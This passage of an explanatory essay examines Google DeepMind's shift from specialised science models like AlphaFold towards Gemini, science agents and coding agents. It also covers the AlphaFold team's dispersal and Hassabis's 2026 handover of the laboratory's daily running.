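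Customer demand is harder to rule out, since ChatGPT was a threat only because people liked it. Still, Google seems to have been more concerned with protecting its old business than with finding a new one. A DeepMind employee who worked on training models described the company as racing to defend search from ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Even an unprofitable chatbot can take visitors away from a search engine.

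Investors also put pressure on Google. In February 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Google would probably have built a general chatbot to reassure shareholders even if it had not feared for its search engine, so the record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

### The slower path Hassabis says he preferred

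Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that".

Under his plan, the best scientists would have worked together on AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken ten or twenty years longer. In the meantime, developers would have used the algorithms they were inventing for AGI to build many narrow systems like AlphaFold, so people would have benefited without waiting for AGI. He blamed the "ferocious commercial pressure race" that followed ChatGPT, and competition between the United States and China, for the course that AI took instead. In June 2026 he also warned of a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School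 of Business (2026).

Without rivalry, developers would probably release systems more slowly and build a wider variety of them, as Hassabis describes. His account is somewhat credible because it matches what DeepMind did before 2023. But he gave it afterwards, when it required no sacrifice from him, and it flatters someone whose company OpenAI had overtaken. Given the friction over AlphaFold, Google might also have refused to pay for twenty years of work on tools that earned little revenue.

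He wanted specialised tools on the way to AGI rather than instead of it, and he sees advantages in what happened: progress is faster, the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss.

Hassabis is optimistic that many more systems like AlphaFold are possible. In his published conversation with Manyika, he discusses his conjecture that a neural network could learn to model most natural systems. Even if he is right, someone would still have to collect the data to model each one.

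### Specialised models since the merger

DeepMind kept building specialised models after Gemini became its main work. In 2025 it announced AlphaGenome, which predicts how a stretch of up to a million letters of DNA controls gene activity. Researchers can run it with and without a mutation and compare the two predictions. This is particularly useful for the 98 per cent of the human genome that doesn't contain instructions for making proteins. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, asked Hassabis through Abram when AI would reliably identify the exact change that causes a patient's disease. He replied that AlphaGenome probably wasn't good enough yet, and that diseases with several contributing mutations would be harder still.

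AlphaEarth Foundations, also from 2025, condenses satellite images and other measurements into a description of every ten-metre square of land, which researchers can use to map crops or forests. DeepMind and Google Research also continue to develop the WeatherNext forecasting models. Matias (2026) writes in *A New Era of Discovery* that in October 2025 WeatherNext predicted with high confidence, five days ahead, that Hurricane Melissa would rapidly intensify and hit Jamaica. Matias is praising a model from Google Research, which he runs, but Jamaica's weather service did use the forecast to warn the public.

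Google could easily afford these specialised models. They satisfy researchers who joined to do science, they bring prestige, and some improve Google's own products. Any one of these reasons would be enough to continue, so we can learn little from that decision about which matters most. But it shows that a company can compete to build general agents without giving up specialised tools.

Google has also used its general model to build a specialised one. It lacked the data to predict flash floods in cities, because nobody had kept a good record of past ones. It used Gemini to extract 2.6 million records from 20 years of news reports, then trained a forecasting model on the resulting dataset, called Groundsource. News coverage varies greatly from place to place, so the records probably do too. But the language model helped to overcome the lack of a public dataset, which is one of the main obstacles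 to building specialised tools.

### Gemini for Science

In May 2026 Google announced Gemini for Science, a set of experimental tools for researchers. Unlike AlphaFold, they aren't restricted to one scientific problem.

| Tool | Google built it with | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Computational Discovery** | Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) and AlphaEvolve | Writes thousands of versions of a program and scores them |
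| **Hypothesis Generation** | Co-Scientist | Proposes, debates and ranks possible explanations |
| **Literature Insights** | NotebookLM | Summarises findings from many papers |
| **Science Skills** | More than 30 scientific databases and tools | Lets an agent look up and analyse biological data |

AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves computer programs. A Gemini model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of its first results was a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969 needs.

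DeepMind had worked on this problem before with AlphaTensor, a specialised relative of AlphaZero. AlphaEvolve was not designed for multiplication, but it beat the best known methods for several of the table sizes AlphaTensor had worked on. Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of Gemini's training, which shortened the whole process by about 1 per cent, and each further improvement adds to that saving.

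ERA does a similar job for scientific software. Matias says researchers have used it to write programs that predict hospital admissions for respiratory illness and the seasonal flow of California's rivers. The scientist still has to supply a well-defined problem and a way to score the answers, as the developer of a specialised model does, but ERA can reduce the need for skilled programmers. If it works as well as Google claims, general agents could make specialised tools much cheaper to build.

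Gemini for Science also appeals to more kinds of customer than AlphaFold did. The chemical company BASF and the payments company Klarna are both trying AlphaEvolve, while the drugmaker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science business and US national laboratories use Co-Scientist (Quartz, 2026). Selling one product to such different customers helps cover the cost of Gemini. But Anthropic launched Claude Science, for biologists, in the same year, and using AI to solve everything else had always been part of DeepMind's mission. Customer demand, competition and that mission would all have led Google to release something like this.

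### An agent that uses AlphaFold

Science Skills combines the two kinds of system by letting an agent built on a general model consult the AlphaFold database, AlphaGenome and other specialised sources. Google's *Gemini for Science* reports that a team used Science Skills to study a rare genetic disease caused by mutations in the AK2 gene. An analysis that normally takes hours took minutes and led to new ideas about how the disease might work.

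The gene AK2 carries the instructions for an enzyme that helps cells manage their energy supply. Children who inherit two faulty copies are born with a severe immune deficiency. Suppose a researcher finds a new AK2 mutation in a patient and asks an agent how it might cause the disease. The steps and results below are invented to show what each system would contribute.

The agent first looks up the gene in UniProt, a protein database, and finds that the mutation replaces one amino acid with another. (If the mutation had been outside the protein-coding part of the gene, the agent could have used AlphaGenome to compare the gene's predicted activity with and without it.) It then retrieves AlphaFold's structure for the normal protein. The confidence score at that position is 93 out of 100, so the agent can reasonably rely on the shape there. It measures a distance of four ångströms from the changed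 amino acid to the pocket where the enzyme holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy.

That result has two possible explanations. The mutation might weaken the enzyme's binding to ATP, or it might make the whole protein unstable, so that the cell destroys it. The agent therefore proposes that a laboratory make the normal and the mutated protein and measure how much of each survives and how fast it works. Weaker binding is more likely if the mutated protein is plentiful but slow, and instability is more likely if there is hardly any of it.

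An agent could easily run the mutated sequence through AlphaFold, get almost the same shape as before, and conclude that the mutation is harmless. That result would be weak evidence, because AlphaFold often predicts nearly the same shape when a single amino acid changes, even if the change is damaging. The general model has to use each specialised tool only for what it is good at, and a biologist should check that it does.

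The agent chose the steps and interpreted the results, but it depended on AlphaFold for the structure. It did some of the work that a person using AlphaFold would otherwise have done, and it made AlphaFold more useful to people who don't know how to analyse protein structures.

The time saved depends on what follows the analysis. If the agent cuts three hours of analysis to ten minutes and the experiment then takes six weeks, the patient's doctors get the answer only 0.3 per cent sooner. But a researcher with 200 mutations could have the agent examine them all, and then test only the most promising few, which would save months.

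### Co-Scientist's tests

Co-Scientist uses several Gemini-based agents to generate hypotheses. Some propose ideas and others criticise them. The system then compares the ideas in pairs and ranks them by the results. Agents combine and refine the best ones, and the process repeats. The ranking reflects the model's own judgment, so only an experiment can show whether the top idea is true.

Matias lists studies of antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis, which is scarring of the liver. In the liver study, Stanford researchers tested drugs aimed at three targets that Co-Scientist had suggested. Drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring in small pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells. Google also asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Specialists chose which suggestions to test, and several of the drugs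 tested slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Neither result shows that the drugs would help patients.

The best-known test was about how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years on the problem and had an answer that it hadn't yet published. Co-Scientist produced the same explanation within two days, as its top-ranked hypothesis. However, the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, and the system had that paper to work from. Combining existing clues so quickly is impressive and useful, but it is a more modest achievement than discovering the mechanism from nothing.

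In all of these tests, people chose the questions, decided which suggestions to pursue, and carried out the experiments. They also chose which successes to publicise, so the studies don't show how often Co-Scientist's ideas fail. For the scientist, it is still mostly an adviser, close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, even though Google calls its parts agents. DeepMind's scientific work has so far shifted more towards breadth than towards letting AI act without people.

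### The AlphaFold team and the move to coding

By summer 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind researchers behind the original papers had left the company. Most of the authors had moved to other projects, some based on Gemini and others in enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and some had gone to Isomorphic Labs. Kohli, who leads the science team, said that the strategy for nine years had been to focus on grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, and that it "has evolved".

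A simpler explanation for this is that the team had finished, though The Decoder treats it as the end of the old approach. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, told Scientific American that the move was not surprising, because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same. DeepMind also says many of the moves happened more than a year earlier. Hard problems remain, but other groups are pursuing them with their own versions of AlphaFold.

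Researchers left AlphaFold because the job was finished, but that does not explain where they went. Fusion and genomics would have been natural choices under the old strategy, unlike coding. Yet John Jumper, who led AlphaFold and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, was working on AI coding by April 2026. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, attributes this to a person familiar with the matter. The Decoder adds that Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, had joined Code Strike, an internal group meant to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

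Google had several reasons to want better coding agents.

- Sales. Woo, in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*, describes an effort to catch Anthropic in the most lucrative uses of AI, including office tasks such as making presentations.
- Better models. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that the company that wins at coding one year gets the data it needs to have the most capable model the next.
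- Automated research. Mishra (2026), in *Google assembling 'coding strike team' to rival Anthropic*, reports that the group aimed to turn coding models into AI researchers that could automate the whole of research and development.

All three reasons existed before 2026. Google already had half a dozen coding products, so it knew that programmers would use them, and DeepMind had understood the appeal of self-improving systems for years. Then Anthropic and OpenAI began winning business customers with coding tools, and some of Google's own engineers came to prefer Anthropic's. Rivalry therefore explains the timing better than the other two reasons, although Google would have worried much less about rivals succeeding at something unprofitable.

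When ChatGPT threatened its search engine, Google concentrated on a general model that could answer questions, and Axios reports that it neglected coding agents as a result. It made agents a priority only after Anthropic had succeeded with them. Google therefore took up general models and agents in the same order as its competitors' successes, which would be less likely if it had been following its own plan or technical results.

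Jumper didn't work on coding at Google for long. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years, a day after Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, are also joining Anthropic. A journalist at Fortune (2026) who has interviewed Jumper many times doubts that he left for money. Anthropic offers work on both biology and coding, so his move is weak evidence that he had lost interest in specialised science. Google's decision to assign one of its most celebrated scientists to coding is better evidence of what the company wanted from him.

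### The change of leadership

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory, including the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai.

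Hassabis said his reason was that AGI was approaching and he wanted time to influence what happens next. Alphabet did not explain the timing, which was awkward because Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that they blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. NDTV reports that investors worried that Google was falling behind. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain and helped lead Gemini, left at the same time to start a company for research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor.

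Outsiders can't tell whether the change came mainly from an anxious board, impatient shareholders or Hassabis's own wishes. Employees told Fortune that it moved power from DeepMind to Google's headquarters in California, where the priority is to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory that built AlphaFold, and he plans to spend more of his time at Isomorphic, where he hopes to help cure diseases such as cancer.
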